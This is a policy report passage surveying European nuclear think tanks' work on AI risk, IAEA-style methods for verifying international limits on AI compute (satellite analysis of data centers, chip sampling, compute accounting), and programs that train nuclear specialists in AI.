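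SIPRI's 2026 yearbook describes AI's role in nuclear forces as probably limited to support work such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026). The head of US Strategic Command had called AI "integral" to his mission that March, but he was talking about analyzing data, so the two accounts may be compatible. However, "monitoring" could include software that influences what a president hears in a crisis.

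### Civilian AI

SIPRI's work on civilian AI was funded instead by the EU's member governments, acting through the Council of the EU. It was a three-year project run with the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) drew on the views of more than 200 experts. Charles Ovink works for the UN office.

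They sorted risks by cause. "Misuse" is deliberate harm, and includes AI-assisted weapons development. Another example is a faked recording that circulated in Slovakia days before the 2023 parliamentary election, in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss how to rig the vote. He lost, although researchers still argue about whether the recording decided the result. "Accidental" harm comes from using AI as intended, and includes loss of human control. "Structural" harm comes from AI's spread through society, for example if it causes mass unemployment and unrest.

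The team asked experts to rate how much three kinds of misuse worried them, from 0 to 5, and to say whether generative AI was "game-changing" in each area because it introduced new threats. The averages below come from the published counts.

| Kind of misuse | Average concern | Experts who called generative AI game-changing |
|---|---|---|
| Political, such as deception or surveillance | 4.9 | 8 of 15 |
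| Cyberattacks | 4.4 | 9 of 14 |
| Physical attacks | 3.7 | 3 of 11 |

The group worried least about physical attacks, the category closest to nuclear organizations' experience. But 15 invited experts are too few to represent a field, and their backgrounds affected their answers. Boulanin and colleagues noticed that AI specialists stressed the new things AI made possible, while specialists in a particular danger compared AI with earlier technologies. For instance, AI researchers tend to worry more than biosecurity experts that chatbots will help people make biological weapons.

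The team called loss of control "highly contested" and cited skeptics who expected progress to slow for lack of data, computing power or better methods. AI companies' statements in July 2026 about automating their research have since weakened that objection.

Boulanin and colleagues avoided ranking the risks by proposing one remedy for nearly all of them, "responsible innovation." Developers would look for possible harms in advance, estimate their likelihood and size, and change the design accordingly. This makes sense for misuse, since a company can test whether its model helps with weapons and then restrict it. It is less convincing for structural risks, because a careful company cannot stop two governments from racing each other. Small companies told the team that misuse was rarely a top priority. The team concluded that companies could not manage the risks alone. They wanted governments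 to support independent testing, and companies to let approved outsiders test models with the safety restrictions removed.

No UN body can deal with the whole subject either, because the UN negotiates on military and civilian AI separately. A commercial model that an army adapts can end up outside both sets of negotiations. The team suggested a joint working group to connect the treaties on chemical, biological, nuclear and certain conventional weapons.

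The EU has gone further than the UN. Developers who sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess the risk of loss of control, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Bruun and colleagues valued the code because companies had been testing for these risks inconsistently. But signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and no Chinese company had signed by January 2026.

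### AI agents

SIPRI came closest to addressing risk from frontier AI itself in a 2025 essay on agents, AI systems that plan and act with little human direction. In it, Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argued that agents that are safe individually may be dangerous together. If one country used an agent to attack computer networks and another used one to defend them, each agent might learn that aggression works best, and the two could then escalate a conflict that neither government wanted.

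Companies mostly test their own AI agents, so the essay proposed neutral test sites where agents from different companies could interact. It described agents as able to do only fairly simple tasks, such as booking flights. They can now do much more, which makes such tests more urgent.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems, paid for the essay. Boulanin and colleagues had observed in their civilian AI report that funders such as Open Philanthropy and Longview influence which risks experts study. SIPRI's funders may influence its research in the same way, since each of the three paid for work close to its own interests. SIPRI's researchers may also have sought out funders who already shared their interests.

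SIPRI has also followed diplomacy on AI between the United States and China. After the September 2026 summit, SIPRI (2026) published an essay on how to build on the progress made there. Prescott of the Carnegie Endowment had been much more critical of the summit.

### The European Leadership Network

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a think tank in London whose members include former ministers, diplomats and military officers from across Europe. It began a project on nuclear decisions in 2020, according to its *Nuclear and New Technologies*. The project studied the combined effect of many new technologies, as NTI's FutureSafe did five years later.

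Members of the European Leadership Network (ELN) take part in some of its research. *ELN workshop report* (2024) describes a two-day meeting, paid for by the German foreign ministry, where members and technical specialists explored whether experimental AI tools could improve decisions and reduce nuclear risk. ELN had already produced a framework governments could use to assess their own safeguards.

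Another project, by the European Leadership Network, concentrated on AI in NC3. *AI-enabled decision making* describes two workshops and a review of British, Chinese, French and Russian sources. A related paper from the network, *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, suggests that the five major nuclear powers jointly pledge to keep people involved in critical nuclear decisions. Four of them have now made similar statements, so a joint pledge would mainly add Russia.

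In a policy brief to the EU, Saltini (2025) recommended that it lead discussion of nuclear risks at international summits on military AI, bring AI into talks on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and fund research to identify the most dangerous uses. The EU can convene such talks, but it has no nuclear weapons and cannot make commitments for France, its only nuclear-armed member. Saltini had previously worked at the European Leadership Network (ELN) and was by then an outside expert for the James Martin Center. ELN's part in Firebreaks builds on this earlier work.

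### Should nuclear specialists help govern AI?

Nearly all of ELN's AI work is about nuclear systems. Jones (2025), in *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, argued that nuclear specialists should help govern AI in general. He was writing for himself, since ELN takes no formal positions. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI is improving fast. Most machine learning experts think human-level systems are more likely than not by 2060, a date that now looks cautious.
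2. The dangers resemble nuclear ones. AI could start an arms race, leave less time for military decisions, and help people make biological weapons. Like nuclear technology, it also has great peaceful benefits.
3. Nuclear specialists have experience with such problems. They know how to build norms, institutions and verification, and how to work with rivals.
4. Current efforts to govern AI are uncoordinated, largely voluntary and hard to enforce.
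5. AI experts reportedly trust nongovernmental and international organizations more than companies or armed forces, which gives nuclear specialists an opening.

Jones therefore wanted nuclear specialists to help AI companies improve their policies for preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear catastrophes, and to invite company staff to workshops and unofficial talks. He also saw the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates nuclear export rules, as a model for AI export controls.

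Jones conceded that states do not control AI as they do nuclear weapons, that nobody has reliable tools to verify limits on it, and that it is harder to contain. Stewart had made similar points in 2023, as had Afina and Lewis. Jones argued that these difficulties were "a reason to lead."

That reply is inadequate because the capable people a difficult problem needs don't have to be nuclear specialists. Jones also gave up part of his third premise when he accepted the objection about verification. His fifth premise is weak because AI safety groups are also nongovernmental and may have more of the trust he describes. He did not discuss the nuclear work that specialists would have to give up.

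Jones's practical suggestions are better than his general argument. A company writing rules against nuclear misuse needs advice from someone who knows what building a weapon requires. The 2023 critics objected to copying the IAEA but not to involving nuclear specialists, so someone could accept all their objections and still follow most of his advice.

### Uppsala and Vienna

The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, has a working group on AI governance. In April 2026 the group brought together about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and students for two days of work with the center's data on arms control agreements. One team studied whether strict verification discourages countries from joining.

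The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Programme* (2026) for its June conference lists the Swedish foreign ministry's director for arms control among the opening speakers. One paper examined bias in AI used to detect nuclear weapons in satellite images. In another, Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute wrote that disarmament scholars often struggle to find funding while funders pay more attention to AI and climate change. He argued that these risks are inseparable from nuclear weapons, and that disarmament should be central to governing all of them.

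The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a training and dialogue center founded by the Swiss government, organized a Track 2 meeting of American and Chinese experts in Vienna on December 5, 2025. Its partners were the James Martin Center and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. Austria's foreign ministry and the James Martin Center set up the Vienna center in 2010, according to Dudenhoeffer's *Past, Present and Future Applications of AI in the Nuclear Sector* (2025).

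The experts met just after the IAEA's first symposium on AI and nuclear energy, and discussed AI mainly as a tool for civilian nuclear plants. According to GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2025), they thought AI could help build plants, support operators' decisions and monitor the perimeter. But AI is unpredictable, would probably make a plant more vulnerable to cyberattack, and could help terrorists attack it. The experts recommended guidelines for using AI safely in nuclear facilities and a study of AI's effects on safeguards, which the symposium had not covered. They also saw room for cooperation to stop nonstate groups from using AI to obtain restricted nuclear technology and materials.

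That last subject is AI-assisted weapons development. GCSP's summary does not mention AI in nuclear command or loss of control, and much of it is about reactor exports and detectors to monitor reactors. The experts thought the two countries were most likely to cooperate on technical matters and on preventing incidents, which may explain the choice of topics. NTI's dialogue in Beijing a year later dealt directly with AI and nuclear weapons.

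### Differences from the American organizations

European institutes get more public money, but their work on AI and nuclear weapons depends heavily on American funding. The Carnegie Corporation paid for SIPRI's 2020 study and its 2025 paper on escalation, and it is paying for Firebreaks. European governments paid for the civilian AI project and an ELN workshop. If the Carnegie Corporation changed its priorities, SIPRI, ELN and the Arms Control Association could all lose money for their work on AI and nuclear weapons at once.

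SIPRI, like the Carnegie Endowment, has a separate AI program. But SIPRI's AI researchers mostly study weapons and the laws of war, while many of the Endowment's came from fields such as Chinese policy, journalism and cybersecurity. The European Leadership Network (ELN), like the Arms Control Association, works through individual projects and outside partners.

SIPRI has covered the three kinds of AI risk in separate publications, while the Federation of American Scientists covered them all in one report. SIPRI has written least about frontier AI. ELN has concentrated on AI in nuclear systems, apart from Jones's commentary. SIPRI has published on laboratory safety and biotechnology exports, but none of these European institutes has a program comparable to NTI's work testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities.

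## Open-source analysts and safeguards specialists apply their methods to AI

Most of the nuclear institutes' work on AI consists of studies and recommendations. A few specialists have done more practical work. They have taken the methods they use to watch missile sites and track uranium, and applied them to data centers and AI chips. Governments that agreed to limit compute would need some such way to check on each other. So far these methods look useful for locating chips, but much less useful for determining what the chips are doing.

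### How the IAEA judges a country

In June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. It evaluates nuclear programs about once a year, using three streams of information. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests organizing checks on AI the same way. The table shows a possible equivalent of each stream for compute.

| Stream | In nuclear safeguards | For AI compute |
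|---|---|---|
| What the state reports | Facilities, and the amount, form and location of nuclear material | Data centers, chips and large training runs |
| What inspectors collect | Counts, weights, samples, seals and camera footage | Counts of chips, camera footage, and readings from devices attached to the chips |
| Other information | News, trade records, satellite images and tips from other governments | News, building permits, chip shipments, satellite images and leaks |

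A state's report is useful even if it is false. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that detailed reports force a dishonest government to tell detailed lies. Inspectors have to know about many sites to disprove a national total, but one visit may be enough to disprove the figure for a single site.

Inspectors visit declared facilities every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The IAEA sets this schedule so that it would notice missing material before a state could finish a weapon, although critics say faster enrichment has made it outdated. Inspectors measure many containers roughly to catch someone who has emptied a few, and a random sample precisely to catch someone who has taken a little from many. Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90% to 95%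 chance of detecting a diversion.

No stream of information is reliable by itself, so the IAEA compares them. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria bought large amounts of barite, a mineral that can go into the heavy concrete around a reactor. Syria told the agency that the barite was for radiation-therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a suspicious building at Dair Alzour. Each fact might have had an innocent explanation, but together they helped the IAEA conclude that the building had very likely been a secret reactor. The agency reached that conclusion several years after the bombing, so cross-checking did not provide an early warning.

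The IAEA is much better at checking what governments declare than at finding what they hide. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret nuclear facilities under the older type of safeguards agreement, and the agency did not notice. Part of Iraq's program was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited, and it was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states have since accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors request access to almost any location. Baker found no known major failure under these protocols, but he found only one country, Iran, that had apparently pursued a bomb while a protocol was in force.

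Even with wider access, inspectors need to know where to look. Baker counted four countries where the IAEA had investigated what proved to be secret nuclear facilities. In three, it began investigating mainly because intelligence agencies had tipped it off. The fourth was Iraq, where the UN had given inspectors special powers after the war.

### Nuclear analysis from public data

Nongovernmental analysts come closest to the IAEA's own work in the third stream. The agency's Open Source Information System searches the web for nuclear keywords and twice a day adds news reports, journal articles, company announcements and social media posts. Software tags each item by country, facility and stage of fuel production, and ranks it by likely relevance. An analyst responsible for that country then spends between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items.

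FAS combines similar material with satellite images. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen came across a short video of a military exercise in Chinese state media. Kristensen worked out where the exercise had taken place and found a training area where China was building missile silos under inflatable domes, like the ones that cover tennis courts in winter. The domes hid the silos but were easy to recognize from above. In 2021, other researchers used the domes to find three more fields with room for 320 silos within about a month. A team at the Middlebury Institute's James Martin Center found one, and Korda found another.

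The images showed that China was building silos, but not how many missiles it would put in them. To estimate that, analysts have to combine images with budgets, treaty data and official documents, and they can rarely check the result. They could in 2010, when the Obama administration disclosed that the United States had 5,113 warheads, just after Kristensen and Robert Norris had settled on an estimate of 5,100. But the United States discloses much more than China does.

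Trade records can reveal things that images cannot, as the barite shipments did. Two other groups that work on such questions are VERTIC, a London charity that specializes in treaty verification, and Open Nuclear Network, which does open-source and technical analysis of nuclear programs. People move between this field and the IAEA. Sarah Laderman, a senior analyst at Open Nuclear Network, used to verify states' declarations as an open-source analyst at the agency, according to 38 North's *Sarah Laderman*. Her colleague Ksenija Trajkovska moved, in a sense, from AI to nuclear work. She had earlier experience with AI systems that monitor security risks, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Ksenija Trajkovska*.

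Machine learning mostly helps analysts decide where to look. Radar satellites can see through clouds and at night, and AI-enabled software can compare two radar images of the same place to detect tiny changes. In Korda's example, an ordinary image shows only that a road leads into a facility, while the radar comparison shows that something, possibly heavy vehicles or construction, disturbed the road between two dates. He thinks the technique could help verify future arms control agreements. Defense Daily's *Remote Sensing Could Help Fill Void In On-Site Nuclear Inspections, FAS Says* reports that FAS has also proposed using satellite images to partly fill the gap left by the end of New START inspections.

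The IAEA uses AI in much the same limited way. Thirty outside experts advised its staff on AI at a workshop in January 2025. The workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, lists sorting open-source items and reviewing surveillance footage among the tasks where AI already helps. But AI cannot replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend its conclusions. The experts expected language models to keep giving plausible but false answers, and often preferred smaller, more transparent programs. AI can also damage the evidence. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, warns of manipulated satellite images.

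### Tracking data centers

The largest AI data centers cover tens or hundreds of football fields, so they are easy to see from space. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, also by Christina Krawec, explains how to identify one. In images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters or less, an analyst can usually make out the pale, flat-roofed halls that hold the chips, the rows of backup generators and the large round fans of the cooling towers. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

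Krawec studied the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. She found that company announcements did not always match the images, which is a good reason to have an independent source. Her method is close to the one used for nuclear sites. Her earlier guide for new analysts, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Guide to Satellite Imagery Analysis for the Nuclear Age*, uses a Chinese reactor as its example and has four steps: establish the context, collect images, analyze them and draw conclusions.

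Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, does this on a larger scale. Its staff find sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, according to its *Methodology*. They then study images, permits and company disclosures, and use models to estimate each site's power, compute and cost. The project started with 13 American sites, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By August 2026 it covered 75 in North America, Europe and Asia, according to *AI Data Centers*.

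Estimating compute from satellite images takes several steps, and each adds uncertainty. Analysts can estimate how much power the chips use from the cooling equipment, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. To convert power into compute, they also have to know which chips are inside, as Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the site had 237 megawatts of power for its computers and compute equal to 199,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It expects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100 equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Because newer chips do more with each watt, compute would more than quadruple while power rose by two-thirds, and someone who could see only the cooling equipment would miss most of the increase in compute.

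Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract from them. Krawec accepts that the images cannot show chips, but thinks they can verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. This modest claim is consistent with Heim and Pilz's objection, but a precise limit on compute could not be enforced with images alone.

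They are also better at following known sites than at finding secret ones. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch acknowledges that it may miss many sites smaller than 100 megawatts, which could add up to a significant amount of compute. Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal which company is using it. Most of the owners Epoch studies are not trying to hide, whereas a government breaking an agreement would publish no permits and could put its chips in an existing building or spread them among several.

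In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas secret data centers could become harder to find as developers get better at training one model across many sites.

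### Krawec's review of 24 IAEA tools

Krawec is the best-documented example of a safeguards specialist who moved into this work. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Meet the People of IAEA Safeguards* confirms that she was a junior officer at the IAEA, where she handled open-source information for safeguards. That job was in information management, not inspection. She later worked for the US Defense Department and Google and founded a consulting company, Earthnote, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Christina Krawec*.

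AI organizations supported this work. The ERA Fellowship, a program for research on AI risk, funded her review of IAEA tools, and a GovAI fellowship funded the data center report. She had also worked on Epoch's project through a mentoring program for AI safety research. FAS edited and published the data center report, with help from Korda on the nuclear side and Oliver Stephenson on the AI side.

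Krawec asked which of the IAEA's 24 tools for evaluating states could have an AI counterpart, rather than whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI," which others had debated at length. She considered how technically difficult each counterpart would be, whether it required several governments to cooperate, who would want it, and whether it could start within a year. She described three in detail.

| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Who must agree | Krawec's rating |
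|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | Nobody | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states report more than they must | Companies publish more about misuse, outside audits and attempts to defeat their safeguards | AI companies | Medium |
| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemized account of nuclear material | A confidential list of all hardware in a data center, including chips, memory and cooling | A central authority with power to demand it | Low |

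The companies already voluntarily publish "system cards," which have described new models' abilities, risks and test results since 2019. Krawec thinks that pressure from researchers could get them to include more, and that governments could help by threatening legislation. A company might then disclose information to show that no law was needed. But it would still choose what to disclose, and would have the most reason to leave out the most damaging information.

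Her ratings measure how easy each tool would be to create, not how much cheating it would catch. The hardest of the three to adopt would probably provide the best evidence. A database of public information is easy to build because it needs nobody's permission, but that also limits it to what people have made public or leaked. At the IAEA, such a database is valuable because analysts can compare it with declarations and inspection results. Analysts using an AI version would at first have little to compare it with. For this reason, Krawec recommends building all three streams. She also recommends an international research program on verification, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI.

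### Counting chips

If governments did require hardware lists, inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips, and inspectors want a 95% chance of discovering that 1,000 are missing. The standard safeguards formula for the number to check is:

n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of declared chips (100,000), d is the number missing (1,000), and β is the risk inspectors accept of not detecting that chips are missing (5%). Inspectors would need to check 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)), or about 299 chips.

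If 1% of the chips are missing, each chip that inspectors choose at random has a 99% chance of being there. The chance that all 299 chips in the sample are there is 0.99^299, or about 5%, so a sample this small is enough. The table shows how the sample size changes.

| Declared chips | Missing chips | Share missing | Chips to check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | about 299 |
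| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | about 300 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | about 2,950 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% | about 25,900 |

The size of the data center hardly affects how many chips inspectors must check, but detecting a small theft takes a large sample. Sampling still suits AI fairly well, since training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Stealing a few chips from each of many sites doesn't help if inspectors visit them all. Someone who took 100 chips from each of 100 such data centers would have about a 74% chance of passing a 299-chip check at any one of them, but almost no chance of passing all 100.

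The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the chips. In the procedure Baker describes, they pick serial numbers at random from the declared list, and the operator must show them those chips. The identifiers must be hard to counterfeit, and the visit must come at short notice so that the operator cannot borrow chips from elsewhere. A missing chip does not prove cheating, since chips break and people misplace them. Inspectors would need a way to investigate missing chips, as the IAEA investigates discrepancies in a state's figures.

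Sampling from the declared list also cannot reveal undeclared chips. To find those, Baker proposes monitoring chip factories, including their machines, purchases and exits. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar with missile factories, each stationing 30 monitors near the other's plants to check what came out. Baker would also have inspectors verify that old chips had been sent to be destroyed.

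Baker estimated that such inspections would have to cover between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detecting a serious violation. He assumed that 2.5 billion chips existed and that such a violation would require between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. The higher figure is about three and a half times the roughly 165,000 items and seals that he estimates the IAEA already checks each year. He calls these calculations extremely rough, and they leave out ordinary consumer chips on the assumption that nobody could use those to get around the rules.

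### What the chips compute

Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they compute, since the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and run a permitted chatbot the next. Unlike uranium enrichment, computation leaves no telltale particles for inspectors to find. Baker also noted that nuclear arms control offers no precedent for checking software.

In a longer paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), he and four coauthors divide this problem in two. Inspectors have to verify that declared work is what the operator says it is, and that nobody is doing large amounts of undeclared work. One approach is "compute accounting," in which the operator keeps a record of everything its chips do. Inspectors verify the record and then check whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation.

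The margin of error has to be small. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for only 90% of those, 7.2 million remain, the equivalent of 10,000 chips running all month. Under Baker's earlier assumption, that many chips running for a year could be enough for a serious violation.

Inspectors might verify the record by repeating some of the declared work on separate computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. Scher and Thiergart call such shared computers a "tall order." They expect the work to be hard to identify from power use alone, since a cheating government could disguise the work. A simpler idea is to limit how much data can flow in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128 could still answer users' questions but could not easily join thousands of others to train a large model.

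Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather evidence, or "layers," each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others:

1. Security features inside the chips record what they do.
2. Devices on the network inspect the data that passes between chips.
3. Sensors outside the chips measure such things as power use.
4. Whistleblower programs encourage staff to report violations.
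5. Inspectors interview staff.
6. National intelligence agencies collect information with spies and other methods.

The first three would give the most detail, but a determined government could probably get around them until researchers solve many technical problems. The last three need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and whether those people are willing to talk or able to lie convincingly. Nuclear history gives some support for relying on them, since intelligence tips prompted most of the IAEA's investigations of secret facilities.

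Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to the six, which puts the skills of FAS and similar groups in a supporting role. That role could still be important, because inspectors could use an image of an unexplained building with a large power supply to decide where to go, as the IAEA has done with comparable images.

Even six working layers would not answer Panda's objection to a cap on compute, that nobody can say how much is dangerous.

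### Whether governments would accept such checks

Baker thinks AI treaties could become about as manageable to verify as nuclear ones if governments make two preparations. They need to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, at an acceptable cost, and they need to start with a limited system that they can strengthen later. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, from research reactors to all declared facilities and then to undeclared ones.

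Baker concedes that governments currently care less about AI risks than about nuclear ones and would probably accept less intrusion. The Cuban Missile Crisis came before the main nuclear treaties, and Iraq's secret nuclear program before the Additional Protocol. If governments strengthen verification mainly after a frightening event, it may not be ready for the first one. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI. Two safeguards specialists, John Carlson and Warren Stern, gave him feedback.

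Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested whether governments demand stricter verification for more dangerous weapons. At the Alva Myrdal Centre's April 2026 event, they scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms;
- how much access inspectors get;
- whether inspectors are independent of the parties;
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them;
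- whether states may use their own satellites and other remote technology;
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover.

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large exceptions. START I, a treaty between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear weapons, scored highest at 58.7. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.8, although the weapons it bans could kill enormous numbers of people. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, scored 36.5. Wan and colleagues think politics explains these cases better than danger does. Washington and Moscow had similar weapons and could make similar demands of each other, which is harder when many countries negotiate. For AI, they expect reporting rules to be easier to achieve than deep access to models and data.

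The scores are best read as a description of what treaties contain, since they do not measure how likely each treaty was to catch cheating. The team chose the weights, giving the most to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. More mechanisms do not always mean better verification, because some add to the count without making cheating harder. For example, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, said that exchanging missile-test data was no longer necessary for checking compliance. The treaty included it because some senators insisted.

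In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government was deciding how much uncertainty it could accept. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, that neither number came from a scientist. The two governments did not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

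Daley expects a similar problem with AI to be self-reinforcing. A country that fears spying will give inspectors less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country will use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets and increase the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse because a rival could learn more from the same records, including ones it had stored for years. A log of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could expand its military computing.

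Daley proposes designing each check so that the inspected country can verify what the inspectors collected and kept. Nuclear inspectors used a simple version of this under New START, when they counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid the design. Such covers are much easier to trust than software that monitors a data center around the clock. Daley admits that nobody has shown his idea would work against a hostile state. But fear of spying has not always prevented agreement. The Soviet Union refused inspections in the early 1970s but accepted them in 1987 for intermediate-range missiles.

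Timing may be a harder problem. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after someone has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. The IAEA's schedule of one to twelve months would often be too slow. Google, for example, trained its large model PaLM on about 6,000 chips in two months. An AI agreement would probably need continuous monitoring, which is more intrusive than most monitoring that states accept for nuclear material. The limit would also need regular revision, because better methods let developers get more from the same compute, and models can gain abilities by reasoning for longer after training ends.

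Some kinds of AI agreement may be impossible to verify with any of these methods. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles. A drone is much easier to hide than a data center, and armies have stronger reasons to keep inspectors away from it.

### Who works on verification

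Few of the people designing these checks have worked on nuclear weapons or safeguards. Of the nine authors (Krawec, Scher, Thiergart, Daley, and Baker and his coauthors), only Krawec has a documented nuclear career. Seven of the others work on AI policy or computing. Oliver Marks is the ninth, and his affiliation, the University of Bristol, does not show his field.

Nine people are a small sample, and other works would give a somewhat different count. The report by Harack and colleagues has 27 authors, including Scher, Baker's coauthor Miles Brundage, and SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin, who came to AI from the study of conventional weapons. Nuclear specialists have so far contributed to compute verification mainly by advising on drafts and through their records of what worked, which AI researchers have studied closely.

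## Training nuclear specialists in AI

Nuclear specialists who want to do more than advise on AI have to learn how it works, and a few programs now teach them. Some teach AI to people who will stay in nuclear jobs, and these can succeed without adding anyone to AI governance. Others prepare people for jobs in AI governance and, if they succeed, may take experienced people away from nuclear work.

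### The older fellowships

Three long-running fellowships bring people into nuclear policy at different stages. The Scoville Peace Fellowship pays recent graduates to work for several months at a policy group in Washington, such as the Arms Control Association. The Carnegie Endowment hires junior fellows soon after college to help its scholars with research for a year. The Stanton Foundation funds fellowships that give scholars a year at a university or research institute to work on nuclear security.

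Scoville and junior fellows can work on AI if their host organizations do, without any change to the fellowships' rules. A Scoville fellow at the Arms Control Association could work on Firebreaks, and a junior fellow could assist the Endowment's AI scholars instead of its nuclear ones. A Stanton fellow has to study nuclear security, though that could include AI's effect on it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a research and membership organization in New York, still has separate posts for the two subjects. Its *CFR Welcomes 2026–27 Class of Visiting Fellows* lists eight people, including one Stanton fellow and one "technologist in residence."

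Nuclear fellowships helped produce AI research before anyone adapted them for that purpose. Edward Geist held two nuclear fellowships before he co-wrote RAND's 2018 study, although one example doesn't show how common this path is. Stanford's CISAC now offers a fellowship on AI in strategic stability and military competition, and others that accept work on nuclear weapons.

Shorter courses can also change a career. The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) has run a boot camp on nuclear policy in San Diego since 2003. For the July 2026 session, it chose 32 early- and mid-career specialists from almost 150 applicants and gave them nearly two weeks of lectures, discussions and policy exercises, according to IGCC (2026).

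Dominic Brennan, a nuclear engineer from Cambridge who graduated from the 2024 boot camp, now studies decision-making software. He recalled that before the boot camp he did not even know which authors on nuclear policy to read (Brennan 2025, *IGCC Postdoc Dominic Brennan Talks Nuclear Reactors, Algorithms, and Emissions*). He joined IGCC's fellowship on technology and international security in September 2025.

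Brennan's research begins with reactor designers' practice of letting an algorithm try millions of designs and pick the best. Engineers who use someone else's code may not know what assumptions are built into it. He plans to divide such decisions into five stages, from defining the problem to choosing the final solution, and to identify where the algorithm raises or lowers nuclear risk. He has moved toward AI while staying in the nuclear field, which is the aim of the newest program for nuclear specialists.

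### The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator

In December 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York approved a two-year grant to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a nonprofit that brings technologists and policymakers together. The grant would pay for a course for 25 to 30 mid-career specialists a year. According to the foundation's grant record, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, the course is needed because most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lack the technical knowledge to judge how AI will affect deterrence, escalation and arms control.

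The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) puts the grant at $400,000. If that covers two groups of 26, it comes to about $7,700 a person, far less than a year's salary for a research fellow. The program can cost this little because members keep their jobs.

The first group's program runs from March to December 2026 and has three main parts:

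- five days in the San Francisco Bay Area, with demonstrations of AI systems and of the methods for testing them;
- monthly online seminars with experts;
- "policy labs," in which small groups develop a tool or framework that officials could use.

The exercises deal with early warning, managing escalation, verification and communication in a crisis. Sahil Shah, who leads the program, thinks discussion of AI and nuclear weapons is often too general, and he wants members to see "how these systems actually behave in the real world." According to the grant record, fellows would develop research projects with mentors, but IST later told applicants that the program was not a research fellowship. Between the grant and the launch, the emphasis seems to have moved toward practical work.

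More than 100 people applied during the 18-day application window, and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) chose 26. The table sorts those 26 by the employers listed in IST's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026).

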